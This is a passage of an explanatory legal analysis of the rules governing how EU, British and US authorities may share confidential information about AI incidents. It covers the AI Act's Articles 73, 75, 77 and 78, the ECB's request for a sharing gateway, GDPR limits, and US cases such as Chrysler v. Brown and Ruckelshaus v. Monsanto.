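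The 2017 commitment would not have covered PIP, because it applies only to drugs and the law treats implants as medical devices. For devices, the EU bodies and the FDA still rely on letters they exchanged in 2005 and 2010. Section 20.89 still limited the sharing of manufacturing secrets in January 2025 (FindLaw, 2025). If the FDA inspected an implant factory today, it would still need the manufacturer's consent under these arrangements to send the EU bodies the parts of the report that contain such secrets.

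## The EU AI Act: what the AI Office and national authorities may pass on

European authorities can warn each other about dangerous AI systems more freely than the FDA could send inspection reports abroad, and the EU AI Act of 2024 requires many such warnings. But the Act allows authorities outside the EU to receive confidential information only under an arrangement that guarantees its secrecy, and no such arrangement for AI seems to exist yet.

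### Who receives incident reports

National market surveillance authorities enforce the Act for AI systems, each in its own country or sector. The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models, the large models that other companies build products on.

Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk AI system must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. The provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. High-risk uses include sorting emergency patients and screening job applicants. The definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, make an incident serious if the system directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

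- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Near misses do not count, so an authority hears of them only if somebody volunteers them.

If a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, Article 55 obliges its developer to tell the AI Office about any serious incident "without undue delay", and national authorities "as appropriate", according to the text quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The law presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. Article 55 doesn't specify a number of days, but a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines in days, and most leading developers signed it in 2025.

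| What happened | High-risk system (Article 73) | Systemic-risk model (code of practice) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach involving the model | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious incident | 15 days | 15 days |

These are the deadlines for a first report, which may be incomplete. National authorities must then notify the Commission immediately of any serious incident, even if they have taken no action.

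Much of this system is not yet working. Article 55 has applied since August 2025. The EU AI Act's *Article 73* formally applied from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect a few days earlier and postponed the rules that define high-risk systems. The postponed rules apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those used in recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until those rules apply, Article 73 probably has no systems to cover.

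The Act will cover high-risk systems that were on the market before the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The European Commission has published draft guidance and a reporting form so that providers can prepare. For now, if a hospital's AI system fails, an authority will usually either find out through other laws, such as those on medical devices, or not find out.

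The amendment also changed who receives some incident reports. The AI Office now has exclusive responsibility for most systems whose provider, or another company in its group, developed the underlying model, and for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Providers of these systems will report incidents to the AI Office instead of a national authority. Where the provider also made the model, national authorities remain responsible for several areas, including AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure, courts and banks' financial services.

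The AI Office must promptly pass the relevant information to the authority of the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. Suppose a company represented in Ireland sells a tool for sorting emergency calls, built on its own model, and the tool delays an ambulance in Spain. The AI Office must tell the Irish authority. The new paragraph does not mention the Spanish authority, which previously would have received the report directly. This is an odd gap in a law about dangerous products, though the AI Office may well tell Spain anyway.

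### What Article 78 protects

Article 78 of the EU AI Act contains the general rules on confidentiality, which the 2026 amendment left unchanged. Its first paragraph requires the Commission, market surveillance authorities, the firms that certify products, and anyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain in their work. They must protect intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code. They must also protect inspections, public and national security, legal proceedings and classified information.

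Unlike section 348 in Britain, Article 78 does not itself set a prison penalty for officials who breach confidentiality. It leaves the details to "Union or national law", so an official's personal risk varies by country.

The paragraph makes an exception for the cases in Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive, which protects, among others, people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. That could help a whistleblower, but it is a poor basis for routine exchanges between authorities. The directive preserves authorities' existing powers to disclose business information, but it does not add new ones or release authorities from their other confidentiality duties. An authority that wants to share a trade secret therefore has to look for permission in the AI Act or another law.

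Under the second paragraph, authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risks and using their powers. They must store it securely and delete it as soon as they no longer need it for its original purpose. The limits on collection and retention reduce the damage from a leak, but they also make patterns harder to notice. If an authority closes a case and deletes the technical file, it can't compare that file with a similar failure a year later. Medicines regulators keep harmless-looking reports for decades because nobody knows in advance which ones will matter.

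The third paragraph is the Act's version of originator control. When national authorities exchange information in confidence with each other or with the Commission, nobody may disclose it "without prior consultation" of the national authority it came from. If police, border, immigration or asylum authorities use certain high-risk systems and disclosure would jeopardise security, whoever wants to disclose the information must also consult the body using the system.

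The sentence is poorly drafted and could also mean that the whole duty to consult applies only to those police and migration cases. A cautious official would consult the originating authority every time. Under either reading, the Act requires consultation but not consent.

Supervisors may not exchange sensitive operational data about the work of police and migration bodies, such as details that could compromise a criminal case. When these bodies develop certain high-risk AI systems themselves, the technical documentation stays on their premises, and only market surveillance staff with the right security clearance may see or copy it.

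The fourth paragraph matters most for safety warnings. Under it, the earlier paragraphs do not affect the rights or duties of authorities to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders. For example, if another provision requires an authority to notify the Commission of an incident, the authority cannot cite trade secrets as a reason not to. The paragraph preserves existing rights and duties but probably does not create new ones. An authority that wants to inform a body with no role under the Act still needs permission under some other law.

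The fifth paragraph allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with authorities outside the EU if the exchange is necessary and respects any relevant international and trade agreements. The recipient must be a "regulatory" authority, and there must be a confidentiality arrangement with its country that guarantees adequate protection. Countries' AI testing bodies will have trouble qualifying as "regulatory" authorities.

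### How the Cyber Resilience Act differs

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of connected products, has a very similar article on confidentiality. The article, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, applies from 11 December 2027. The main difference is that an authority that receives information in confidence needs the "prior agreement" of the market surveillance authority that supplied it before disclosing it.

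Suppose the Dutch authority tells its Spanish counterpart in confidence that a Dutch company's smart doorbell has a flaw that lets strangers watch the video. The Spanish authority wants to tell a Spanish consumer agency, which no law requires it to inform. Under the AI Act's wording, it would have to consult the Dutch authority but could share the information even if the Dutch authority objected. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, it could not share the information if the Dutch authority refused or didn't reply.

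The Dutch authority could use this veto to protect a domestic company, and the same temptation keeps bank supervisors quiet about their national champions. But the veto may also encourage the authority to share its suspicions early, because it keeps control over who receives them. EU banking law also requires express agreement for some disclosures, and bank supervisors still exchange a great deal within their colleges. The Cyber Resilience Act, like the AI Act, preserves authorities' rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, so the veto mainly affects disclosures that no other rule provides for.

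The Cyber Resilience Act allows exchanges with a wider range of foreign recipients than the AI Act does. It refers to "relevant authorities" of other countries, while the AI Act refers to "regulatory authorities". A government laboratory that tests products but cannot fine anyone could easily count as a relevant authority. Both laws still require a confidentiality arrangement.

### When the information is with the model's developer

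A national authority investigating a product may find that the fault lies in the model underneath, about which the product's provider knows little. Article 75 gives the authority a way to get help from the AI Office:

1. The authority must be unable to finish investigating a high-risk system because it cannot get information about the model, despite making all appropriate efforts.
2. It sends the AI Office a reasoned request.
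3. The AI Office enforces access to the information.
4. Within 30 days at most, the AI Office supplies whatever it "considers to be relevant" to whether the system breaks the rules.

The authority must then keep the information confidential under Article 78. The 2026 amendment did not change this procedure, which is one of the few provisions on sharing with a firm deadline. But the AI Office decides which information is relevant, and the test is relevance to a breach of the rules, which is narrower than relevance to safety. It could supply test results on the fault and leave out other capability information that would worry the national authority. The Act also applies the mutual assistance procedure from the EU's general product safety law. That procedure lets an authority refuse a request that is poorly justified or would seriously disrupt its own work, so the AI Office may be able to refuse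 on the same grounds.

The amendment did, however, limit when national authorities can use this procedure. They need an investigation of their own to use it, and they can no longer supervise providers whose systems fall exclusively under the AI Office's supervision. If they suspect one of those providers, they can ask the AI Office to look into it. The AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. If it acts, it must keep the national authority informed of major developments "without disclosing any confidential information", so the authority that made the request may never see the evidence.

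Other parts of the amendment require sharing. When outside experts or auditors help the AI Office monitor a system, the Office must share their findings with the relevant national authorities. Bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents through the market surveillance authority, which must provide them without undue delay.

The amendment also contains two purpose limitations. The AI Office may use what it collects with its new powers over AI systems only for the purposes of the AI Act. The Commission also supervises online platforms under the Digital Services Act, and a recital allows officials to use information obtained under one of these laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees. Recitals are not binding by themselves, but courts use them to interpret laws, so one Commission team might need a company's permission to use what another team had learned about it.

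### A fault in a hospital

Suppose that in 2029 a hospital in Ghent, Belgium, uses an AI system that ranks emergency patients by urgency. The German company that first sold the system in late 2028 built it on an American developer's model, which carries systemic risk. After an update, the model starts misreading an abbreviation in Dutch medical notes. The system puts a man who is having a heart attack at the back of the queue, and he dies.

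If the system does not count as a medical device, the case belongs to the Belgian market surveillance authority, because different companies made the model and the system.

| When | Who learns of the death | From whom |
|---|---|---|
| Once the hospital identifies a serious incident | The German company and the Belgian authority | The hospital |
| Within 10 days | The Belgian authority, in a formal report | The German company |
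| Immediately afterwards | The Commission | The Belgian authority |
| Without undue delay, once the developer learns its model was involved | The AI Office | The American developer |
| After the Belgian authority has evaluated the system | Other member states | The Belgian authority |

The Belgian authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of the report. It could have the system switched off in Ghent long before anyone understands the cause. If the German company cannot explain the failure and the developer refuses to, the authority asks the AI Office. If it makes that request six weeks after the death, it could receive an answer four weeks later.

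This delay endangers other hospitals more than any secrecy rule does. Suppose a hospital in Seville uses a different company's product, built on the same model. The Belgian authority must inform other member states when it finds that a system breaks the rules and that the problem extends beyond Belgium, but that notice is about the German company's system. If the company refuses to fix it, the Belgian authority must send a second notice with details of the supply chain, from which the Spanish authority could recognise the model. If the company cooperates, the Act does not expressly require those details, and the Spanish authority may not realise that the warning concerns Seville.

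The AI Office is in the best position to connect the reports, because it can receive them from both Belgium and the developer. Article 55 does not require it to pass the developer's report on to national authorities, but Article 78 would not stop it from warning them. So if Seville heard nothing, the most likely reason would be that the AI Office had not yet understood the fault or had not thought to send a warning.

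Software that ranks patients will often count as a medical device. For medical devices, Article 73 requires a report under the AI Act only for breaches of fundamental rights, so the German company would report the death under medical device law instead, to officials who know more about devices than about general-purpose models. The Act still requires national authorities to notify the Commission of "any serious incident", but it is doubtful whether this includes a death that the provider did not have to report under the Act. If it does not, the AI Office might depend on the developer's report, which the developer can write only if somebody tells it what happened in Ghent.

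### Whether British or American testers may be told

The AI Office might want help from the British AI Security Institute, which has tested many of the leading models. To receive confidential information under Article 78, the institute would have to be a regulatory authority, and it probably isn't one. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) finds that the AI Office supports the application of rules and investigates infringements, while the institute does neither. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models. The US Department of Commerce's testing centre also works by agreement with developers, so the same objection applies to it.

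Even a foreign regulator would need a confidentiality arrangement. The EU has many agreements about AI, and *How the EU cooperates its way into the global AI race* (Blablová, Němečková et al., 2026) maps its cooperation with twelve partners. But no published agreement seems to guarantee confidentiality in the way that Article 78 requires. The closest is probably the AI Office's arrangement with Singapore, which according to EU Reporter covers exchanges of information and joint testing of general-purpose models. That description includes no guarantee of confidentiality, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute is mainly a research and testing body.

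Britain and the EU may soon reach an arrangement. Their existing trade agreement provides for regular dialogues on cybersecurity and a review in 2026 (Members' Research Service of the European Parliament, 2026). That November their leaders announced a "digital partnership" for the following year. It could cover AI safety, but its details are still open (Shepherd, 2026, *UK-EU 'digital partnership' proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders*). If the negotiators want the AI Office to share confidential files with the institute, they will need to address the institute's status as well as how it would keep the files secret.

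Testing bodies elsewhere have made such agreements with each other much faster. The UK AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* promised joint tests and shared access to models. In 2026 Britain also agreed to share information with Australia and Canada about the capabilities of the most advanced models, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* and the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). These bodies probably find it easier to cooperate because they do not fine developers.

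In the Ghent case, the AI Office could still describe the fault to the British and American testers in general terms, leaving out anything confidential, or ask the developer to consent to fuller disclosure. The easiest option would probably be to ask the developer to contact the testers directly, since the leading American developers already work with both bodies. If the system were a medical device, the FDA would clearly count as a regulatory authority, and the letters it exchanged with the EU on devices might cover the information, in which case the FDA could learn more about the failure than the American government's AI testers.

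Thurnherr and colleagues recommend that the AI Office and the British institute use compatible definitions and share incidents reported to them, except the most sensitive cases, such as cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. Withholding details that would help an attacker is sensible, but a general warning about the same incident could still be valuable.

### Whether developers hide behind trade secrets

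Gauci argues in *Secrecy Without Oversight* that Article 78 lets companies obstruct supervision. In Gauci's account, an authority must justify its request for information, but a company can delay by merely claiming a trade secret. Authorities then have to fight for access while companies redact or withhold documents.

Gauci is right that the Act has no quick procedure for settling such disputes, but overstates what Article 78 does. Gauci quotes wording about not hindering enforcement that is not in the article, and treats the "strictly necessary" test as a limit on disclosure, when it limits what authorities may request. Other articles give market surveillance authorities a right to full access to a high-risk system's documentation and training data, where relevant and limited to what they need for their tasks. They can obtain source code only if they need it to check compliance and other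 methods have failed. The Act does not let a company refuse access on the grounds that the material is secret, since the authority must keep it secret too.

Gauci's best evidence is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check, and the credit agency cited trade secrets when she asked how it had assessed her. The Court held that the agency had to show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh the agency's interests against the customer's and decide whether it could be withheld. The case shows that at least one company overused the trade secrecy objection and that EU law can overcome it. Gauci gives no figures for how often developers refuse authorities, and the high-risk rules are too new for anyone to have collected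 any.

The opposing view is that developers disclose more when they trust authorities to keep their secrets. The AI Security Institute is good evidence for this. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that it has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, although developers give it access only out of goodwill. The legislators had a slightly different aim for Article 78, which the European Commission's *Recital 167* page gives as "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities. This cooperation also depends on keeping secrets.

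Secrecy probably affects mandatory reports less, because developers can be fined for withholding them. It matters more for near misses, which developers need not report, and for how much detail they put in a mandatory report. But developers may worry as much about punishment as about leaks. The Commission has tried to address the fear of punishment by making clear that a serious incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal notes.

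The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Gauci's complaint is about getting information from companies, while the argument for secrecy is about what happens to it afterwards. Gauci proposes secure facilities where experts could examine algorithms. Companies would have 30 days to justify their confidentiality claims, after which the authority would get access in a secure setting. An honest developer would lose little under these rules, since its secrets would stay with people bound to keep them.

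## Bank supervisors and data protection authorities under the EU AI Act

A bank that uses AI to decide who gets a loan can have three supervisors. The ECB checks that large banks in the euro area are financially sound. A market surveillance authority enforces the AI Act, and a data protection authority deals with complaints about how the bank handles applicants' personal data. The AI Act directs market surveillance authorities to pass useful findings to the ECB, but it does not clearly allow the ECB to pass its own findings to them.

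### One credit score, two supervisors

The Act treats systems that score people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but not the internal models that banks use to calculate how much capital they need. The two are closely linked because EU banking law requires an internal model to play an essential role in approving loans. This requirement is meant to stop a bank from showing its supervisor one model and using another on its customers. The European Central Bank (2026) warned in its opinion CON/2026/10 of 13 March that, because of this link, a bank could receive conflicting guidance from two supervisors.

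Suppose that in 2028 a large bank receives 10,000 loan applications and its scoring system approves 7,000. The bank expects 2 per cent of these borrowers, or 140 people, to default, and 143 do. The forecast looks excellent to the ECB. But the 3,000 rejected applicants include 400 people with employers abroad, whose payslips the bank's software could not read. It entered their income as zero. None of them got a loan, so repayment data cannot show that the system misjudged them.

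ECB inspectors notice the zeros while checking the bank's data. They ask for a correction but do not treat it as urgent, since turning away good customers rarely threatens a bank's solvency. Meanwhile, the market surveillance authority receives complaints from immigrants, and the bank tells the authority that these applicants are riskier.

| | ECB | Market surveillance authority |
|---|---|---|
| What it checks | Capital, governance and the accuracy of default forecasts | Compliance with the AI Act, including data quality and bias |
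| What it knows | The software enters some incomes as zero | The bank rejects most applicants with employers abroad |
| What it lacks | The effect on applicants | The cause |
| Whether it may tell the other | No explicit legal basis | Yes, and it should do so without delay |

The market surveillance authority can demand the system's documentation and training data, so it would probably find the error eventually. Until then, the bank would keep rejecting people while the authority repeated work that another authority had already done. The ECB also needs information from the market surveillance authority. If that authority discovers that a supplier changed the scoring system without telling the bank, the ECB will want to know what else the supplier can change.

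Sharing information would not settle every disagreement. The ECB might want the bank to keep a variable that predicts defaults, while the market surveillance authority wants it removed because it acts as a proxy for nationality. The ECB acknowledged that the requirements could still conflict and that the two supervisors would probably assess each model at different times.

### The ECB's request

Under Article 74 of the AI Act, market surveillance authorities that supervise banks within the euro area's supervisory system should report to the ECB anything of potential interest to it. The ECB reads this duty as covering only authorities that are themselves bank supervisors. National financial supervisors enforce the Act for banks by default, but a member state may choose another body. If it chooses a digital agency, for example, the duty may not apply, and the agency and the ECB might not share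 information with each other.

In a working document attached to the opinion, the European Central Bank (2026) wrote that professional secrecy lets it share confidential supervisory information only where EU law explicitly allows this. Article 74 of the AI Act covers reports to the ECB but not reports from it, and Article 78 does not list the ECB among the authorities that may exchange information. The banking law provisions that allow information sharing do not name AI supervisors either, just as they did not name anti-money-laundering supervisors before 2018.

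The ECB's reading seems right. The rule is awkward even where one national organisation supervises both banks and their AI. The ECB already sends such an organisation confidential findings under banking law, but that law limits their use mainly to banking supervision, so officials in the same organisation who enforce the AI Act probably cannot rely on them.

The ECB asked for an explicit right to share relevant information on a need-to-know basis and under professional secrecy. Its proposed wording would have required market surveillance authorities to report to bank supervisors ("shall report") but only allowed bank supervisors to share information in return ("may share"). The ECB could therefore still have withheld information about a bank in trouble.

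The European Parliament and Council did not grant the request. They mentioned the opinion in the preamble to Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the July amendment to the AI Act, but left Articles 74 and 78 unchanged and gave no reason. They had time to act on the opinion. According to the Council of the EU's *Cover note* (2026), it arrived on 13 March, almost four months before they signed the regulation. They may have thought a new exception to bank secrecy belonged in banking law.

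They also did not adopt the ECB's proposal to exempt credit scoring that uses only linear or logistic regression, simple statistical methods that are easy to inspect. Banks use these methods widely, so more scoring systems than the ECB wanted may have two supervisors.

The gap probably hasn't harmed anyone so far. The high-risk rules for credit scoring do not apply until December 2027, and the ECB did not describe any case where it had to withhold a warning. For now, the ECB can order the bank to correct its data, or encourage the bank to inform the market surveillance authority itself. Banking law also lets the ECB disclose information in a summary that doesn't identify any bank. That might be enough here, because an authority told that some scoring systems read missing incomes as zero would know what to look for.

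### Authorities that protect fundamental rights

The same amendment gave other authorities the two-way exchange of information that the ECB had asked for. Article 77 of the AI Act covers national bodies that enforce EU fundamental rights law, such as data protection authorities and equality bodies, which deal with discrimination. Under the original Act, these bodies could request documentation about certain high-risk systems and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. They now send their requests to that authority, which must grant access and, where necessary, get the material from the company.

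The new text covers information as well as documentation, and it drops the restriction to listed high-risk systems. It also requires both sides to exchange information when necessary to enforce the AI Act or the other EU laws concerned. An equality body that suspects the bank of discrimination could therefore send its evidence to the market surveillance authority and receive the bank's bias tests. If the documents are not enough to establish whether the bank discriminated, the equality body can ask the authority to organise a technical test of the system.

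Two European bodies had commented on the Commission's draft in January: the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS). In their *EDPB-EDPS Joint opinion 1/2026* (2026), they welcomed a central point of contact. They were concerned, however, that an intermediary could make the procedure less efficient, as DLA Piper's *Navigating Simplification Without Sacrificing Safeguards* explains. The law firm Abreu Advogados, in *Opinion on the proposed “Digital Omnibus on AI” Regulation* (2026), summarised their recommendations. The legislators followed two of these four:

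| Recommendation | In the final law? |
|---|---|
| Market surveillance authorities pass on requests without judging whether they are necessary | No |
| They provide the information without undue delay | Yes |
| Data protection authorities keep their independence and existing powers | Yes |
| The law clarifies how mutual assistance works across borders | No specific procedure |

Article 77 grants access only where a body needs it to fulfil its mandate, but does not specify who decides whether the access is necessary. This gap could cause the most trouble, because a market surveillance authority could refuse a request it considered excessive, or spend weeks asking for reasons. Some review of requests protects companies from searches that lack specific grounds. But EU law requires data protection authorities to be independent, and a product safety official is poorly placed to judge what they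 need.

If a market surveillance authority doesn't cooperate, data protection authorities can still use their own powers to demand information directly from companies. Many equality bodies have weaker powers, so a lack of cooperation would hinder them more. Requests about systems that only the AI Office supervises presumably go to that office, which acts as their market surveillance authority.

An authority also can't ask about a system unless it knows the system exists. The Commission had proposed to stop requiring providers to register systems that fall into a high-risk category but that they consider harmless. The EDPB and EDPS objected that this would slow authorities down, according to Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*. The legislators kept the requirement but shortened the registration form.

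### When data protection law limits an exchange

The ECB could describe the missing incomes without naming any applicants, so data protection law is not what stops it from sharing the information. It would be harder to describe a chatbot's harm to one person without identifying that person.

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot about her depression, her medication and her sister's drinking. The chatbot advises her to stop taking the medication, and she ends up in hospital. A market surveillance authority obtains the conversation and wants to send it to the medicines regulator.

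Both authorities need a legal basis to send or receive the conversation, and a clearly written gateway usually provides it. The ECB and the AI Office are EU bodies, so a separate data protection regulation applies to them. It generally requires a national authority that wants personal data from them to show that it needs the data for a public task.

Purpose limitation would probably not prevent this exchange, because both authorities want to protect people from the same kind of harm. It would be a much greater obstacle if the police wanted the conversation to find out whether the woman had bought drugs illegally. Legislators can authorise sharing even for an incompatible purpose, but the law that does so must be necessary and proportionate.

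The woman's health makes the exchange harder. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the processing of data about health, religion, ethnic origin and other sensitive matters unless an exception applies, such as a substantial public interest recognised in law. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice held that when a company collects data together and cannot separate them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition. An authority therefore cannot treat a chat log as ordinary data just because most of it is small talk.

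Often the authority can describe the chatbot's advice and the kind of conversation that led to it instead of sending the log. If testers need the exact wording to reproduce the fault, staff can replace the personal details with invented ones and check that the chatbot still makes the same mistake.

Replacing names with codes may also help. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's bank resolution authority had collected comments from investors in a failed bank, replaced their names with codes, and passed the comments to the consultants Deloitte. The Court of Justice held that coded data are not necessarily personal data for a recipient who cannot identify the people concerned. The sender can identify them, so it must still comply with data protection law. However, a long conversation about someone's family and illness may identify that person even without a name.

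The AI Act has a stricter rule for sensitive data that companies use to look for bias. If the bank tests its scoring system with data on applicants' ethnic origin, the new Article 4a forbids it from sharing the data with other parties or giving them access. The bank must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first. It can still show an authority its test results, but by the time anyone complains, it may have lawfully deleted the data needed to repeat the test.

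Sending personal data outside the EU requires a further justification. The Commission has decided that British law protects personal data adequately, so a European authority can send data to Britain much as it would within the EU. The corresponding decision on the United States covers only companies that join a certification scheme, and federal agencies cannot join. Securities regulators dealt with a similar problem in 2019 through an administrative arrangement in which they promised safeguards, including limits on onward sharing. AI supervisors could copy this arrangement, but Article 78's separate confidentiality requirement would still apply.

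### What officials wrongly believe the law forbids

Officials sometimes think privacy law is stricter than it is. In April 2007 a student at Virginia Tech, an American university, killed 32 people. Campus police, counsellors and administrators had each known about some of his disturbing behaviour. They told the state's review panel they had believed federal privacy laws barred them from telling one another or his parents. The panel found that those laws gave "ample leeway" to share information in potentially dangerous situations.

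The wording of the law had encouraged their caution. One federal privacy rule required its emergency exception to be read strictly, until the US Department of Education removed that requirement in 2008.

The ECB looked for a legal gateway for sharing information, explained why it had found none, and asked the legislators to create one, so its difficulty is not a mistake of this kind. An official who refuses even to describe a chatbot's fault because the file contains health data would be making a mistake much closer to that of the staff at Virginia Tech.

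### The duty to consult

*Meta v Bundeskartellamt* is mainly about what an authority must do when its case depends on a law that another authority enforces. In 2019 the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, decided that Facebook had abused its dominant position by requiring users to let it combine their accounts with data about them from other websites and apps. The Bundeskartellamt relied on a finding that this breached the GDPR, and the company objected that only data protection authorities could make such a finding.

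The Court of Justice held that a competition authority may do so where this is necessary to establish an abuse. But it must cooperate with the data protection authorities:

1. It must check whether a data protection authority or the Court has already ruled on the same or similar conduct. If so, it may not depart from that ruling, though it can draw its own conclusions under competition law.
2. It must consult the data protection authorities if the ruling is unclear, if they are already investigating, or if nobody has investigated but it suspects a breach.
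3. They must reply within a reasonable time, either with information that resolves the doubt or by telling it whether they intend to act.
4. If they do not reply in time or do not object, it may continue.

The Bundeskartellamt told the Court that it had contacted the German federal, Hamburg and Irish data protection authorities, the last of which was responsible for Facebook's European headquarters. None was investigating similar facts, and none objected.

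The GDPR has no specific rules on cooperation with competition authorities, so the Court derived the duty from the principle of sincere cooperation in the EU treaties. That principle applies well beyond competition law, so a market surveillance authority whose case against the bank depended on a GDPR breach would probably have to consult the data protection authority too.

But the judgment would do little to help the ECB. Inspectors who notice missing incomes are not ruling on whether the bank has broken the AI Act, so the judgment would not require them to consult anyone. The Court was also filling a gap in the GDPR, whereas banking law expressly forbids disclosure unless a gateway allows it. The judgment does not suggest that a duty to consult overrides such a prohibition. If a data protection authority fails to reply, the only consequence the Court spelled out is that the authority that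 consulted it may go ahead.

The EDPB has since advised data protection and competition authorities to consider creating a single point of contact for other regulators, according to Europrivacy. In a separate joint opinion on the EU's data rules, the EDPB and EDPS asked legislators to let different regulators, including data protection authorities, exchange information on enforcement, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton. This suggests they do not think a duty to consult can replace a legal gateway for sharing information.

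## United States: trade secret law and AI incident reports to states and federal agencies

Federal officials in the United States are in much the same position as the ECB: they may pass on a company's confidential information only if some law authorises it. State officials have more freedom, and most compulsory reports about AI go to them. No federal law generally requires developers to report dangerous behaviour by their models before it causes concrete harm, according to Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*

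### The Trade Secrets Act

The federal Trade Secrets Act, section 1905 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, binds federal officers and employees and a few others, such as company staff temporarily assigned to an agency. It does not mention state or foreign officials. Anyone who breaks it must be removed from their job and faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both. Prosecutions are rare, but a company can ask a court to stop an agency from making an unlawful disclosure.

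The Trade Secrets Act protects not only trade secrets but also information about a company's processes, operations and "style of work". A report on how a developer's monitoring failed describes the developer's operations, so the Act may cover it even if a competitor could learn nothing from it.

The ban applies to disclosures "not authorized by law", and the Act has no general exception for sharing with another agency. The leading case on that phrase is *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979). Chrysler had given the government data on its hiring of women and minorities, and officials planned to release some of it under Labor Department regulations. The Supreme Court held that a regulation can authorise disclosure only if it has the force of law and rests on a power that Congress granted. The Labor Department's regulations rested largely on an executive order, and the Court found no sufficient link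 to any statute.

That is a problem for any reporting scheme the White House sets up by itself. A presidential instruction to share reports would probably not satisfy *Chrysler* if the information were going to the public. The law is less clear on sharing within the government. A government lawyer could argue that sending a file to another agency for official work is not the kind of disclosure Congress wanted to punish.

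The Paperwork Reduction Act gives this argument some support. It lets agencies share information they collected by asking ten or more people or companies the same questions, and it subjects the recipient's staff to the same secrecy penalties as the collecting agency's staff. But the sharing must be consistent with other law, including the Trade Secrets Act, and a single voluntary report may not count as a collection. A cautious official would look for a more specific statute or ask the developer for consent.

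### What the public can request

Anyone can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act, but its Exemption 4 lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information. For decades, most courts treated information as confidential only if releasing it would probably cause substantial competitive harm, or would make it harder for the government to obtain such information in future.

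The Supreme Court rejected the requirement of competitive harm in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked how much each shop in the country received in food stamps. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether information can be confidential without that assurance. Three justices would have kept a requirement of genuine harm, much as the EU's Court of Justice did in *Baumeister*.

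*Argus Leader*, a case about public access, probably also widened what officials must keep from each other. In 1987 a federal appeals court in Washington held that the Trade Secrets Act covers at least everything that Exemption 4 does. If that is still right, an official who shares confidential commercial information without legal authority can violate the Act even if the disclosure would not hurt the company.

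A developer that wants secrecy therefore has good reason to label its report confidential and get the agency's written assurance of confidentiality before sending it. The assurance makes it harder for journalists and competitors to get the report, but it also makes it harder for the agency to warn anyone else, unless the agency reserves the right to share the report with other authorities.

### When the government must pay

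The US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this rule can cover trade secrets in safety data. Monsanto, a chemical company, had submitted health and environmental studies to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in order to sell pesticides. It objected when Congress let the EPA disclose some of these studies and use them to assess competitors' products.

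The outcome depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto handed over each study.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law then promised | Could later use or disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing specific | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | The EPA would not disclose designated trade secrets, or use them for a competitor without permission | Yes |
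| After 30 September 1978 | The EPA could use and disclose the data on stated terms | No |

For its earliest data, Monsanto relied on the Trade Secrets Act. The Court replied that a general criminal statute does not promise confidentiality to companies that submit data. Monsanto could reasonably base its investments on confidentiality only if it had an explicit guarantee. Even where there was a taking, the company could claim money afterwards but could not stop the disclosure.

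The Court also limited what counts as a loss. A trade secret's value lies in the advantage it gives over competitors, so the government has not taken one when sales fall because publication revealed that a product is harmful. A developer could therefore claim compensation if an agency published the developer's training methods after promising to keep them secret, but not merely because customers left after learning what its AI agent had done. Sending the methods to a second agency that also keeps them secret should rarely be a taking, since competitors learn nothing.

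Legislators can reduce the risk by stating in advance who may see a report, although this does not always work. Massachusetts required cigarette makers to submit lists of the ingredients in each brand, which the state could publish. A federal appeals court struck down that requirement in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) as an unconstitutional taking. An AI law that lets authorities exchange reports confidentially is much safer from such a challenge than one that lets them publish the reports.

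### The state laws

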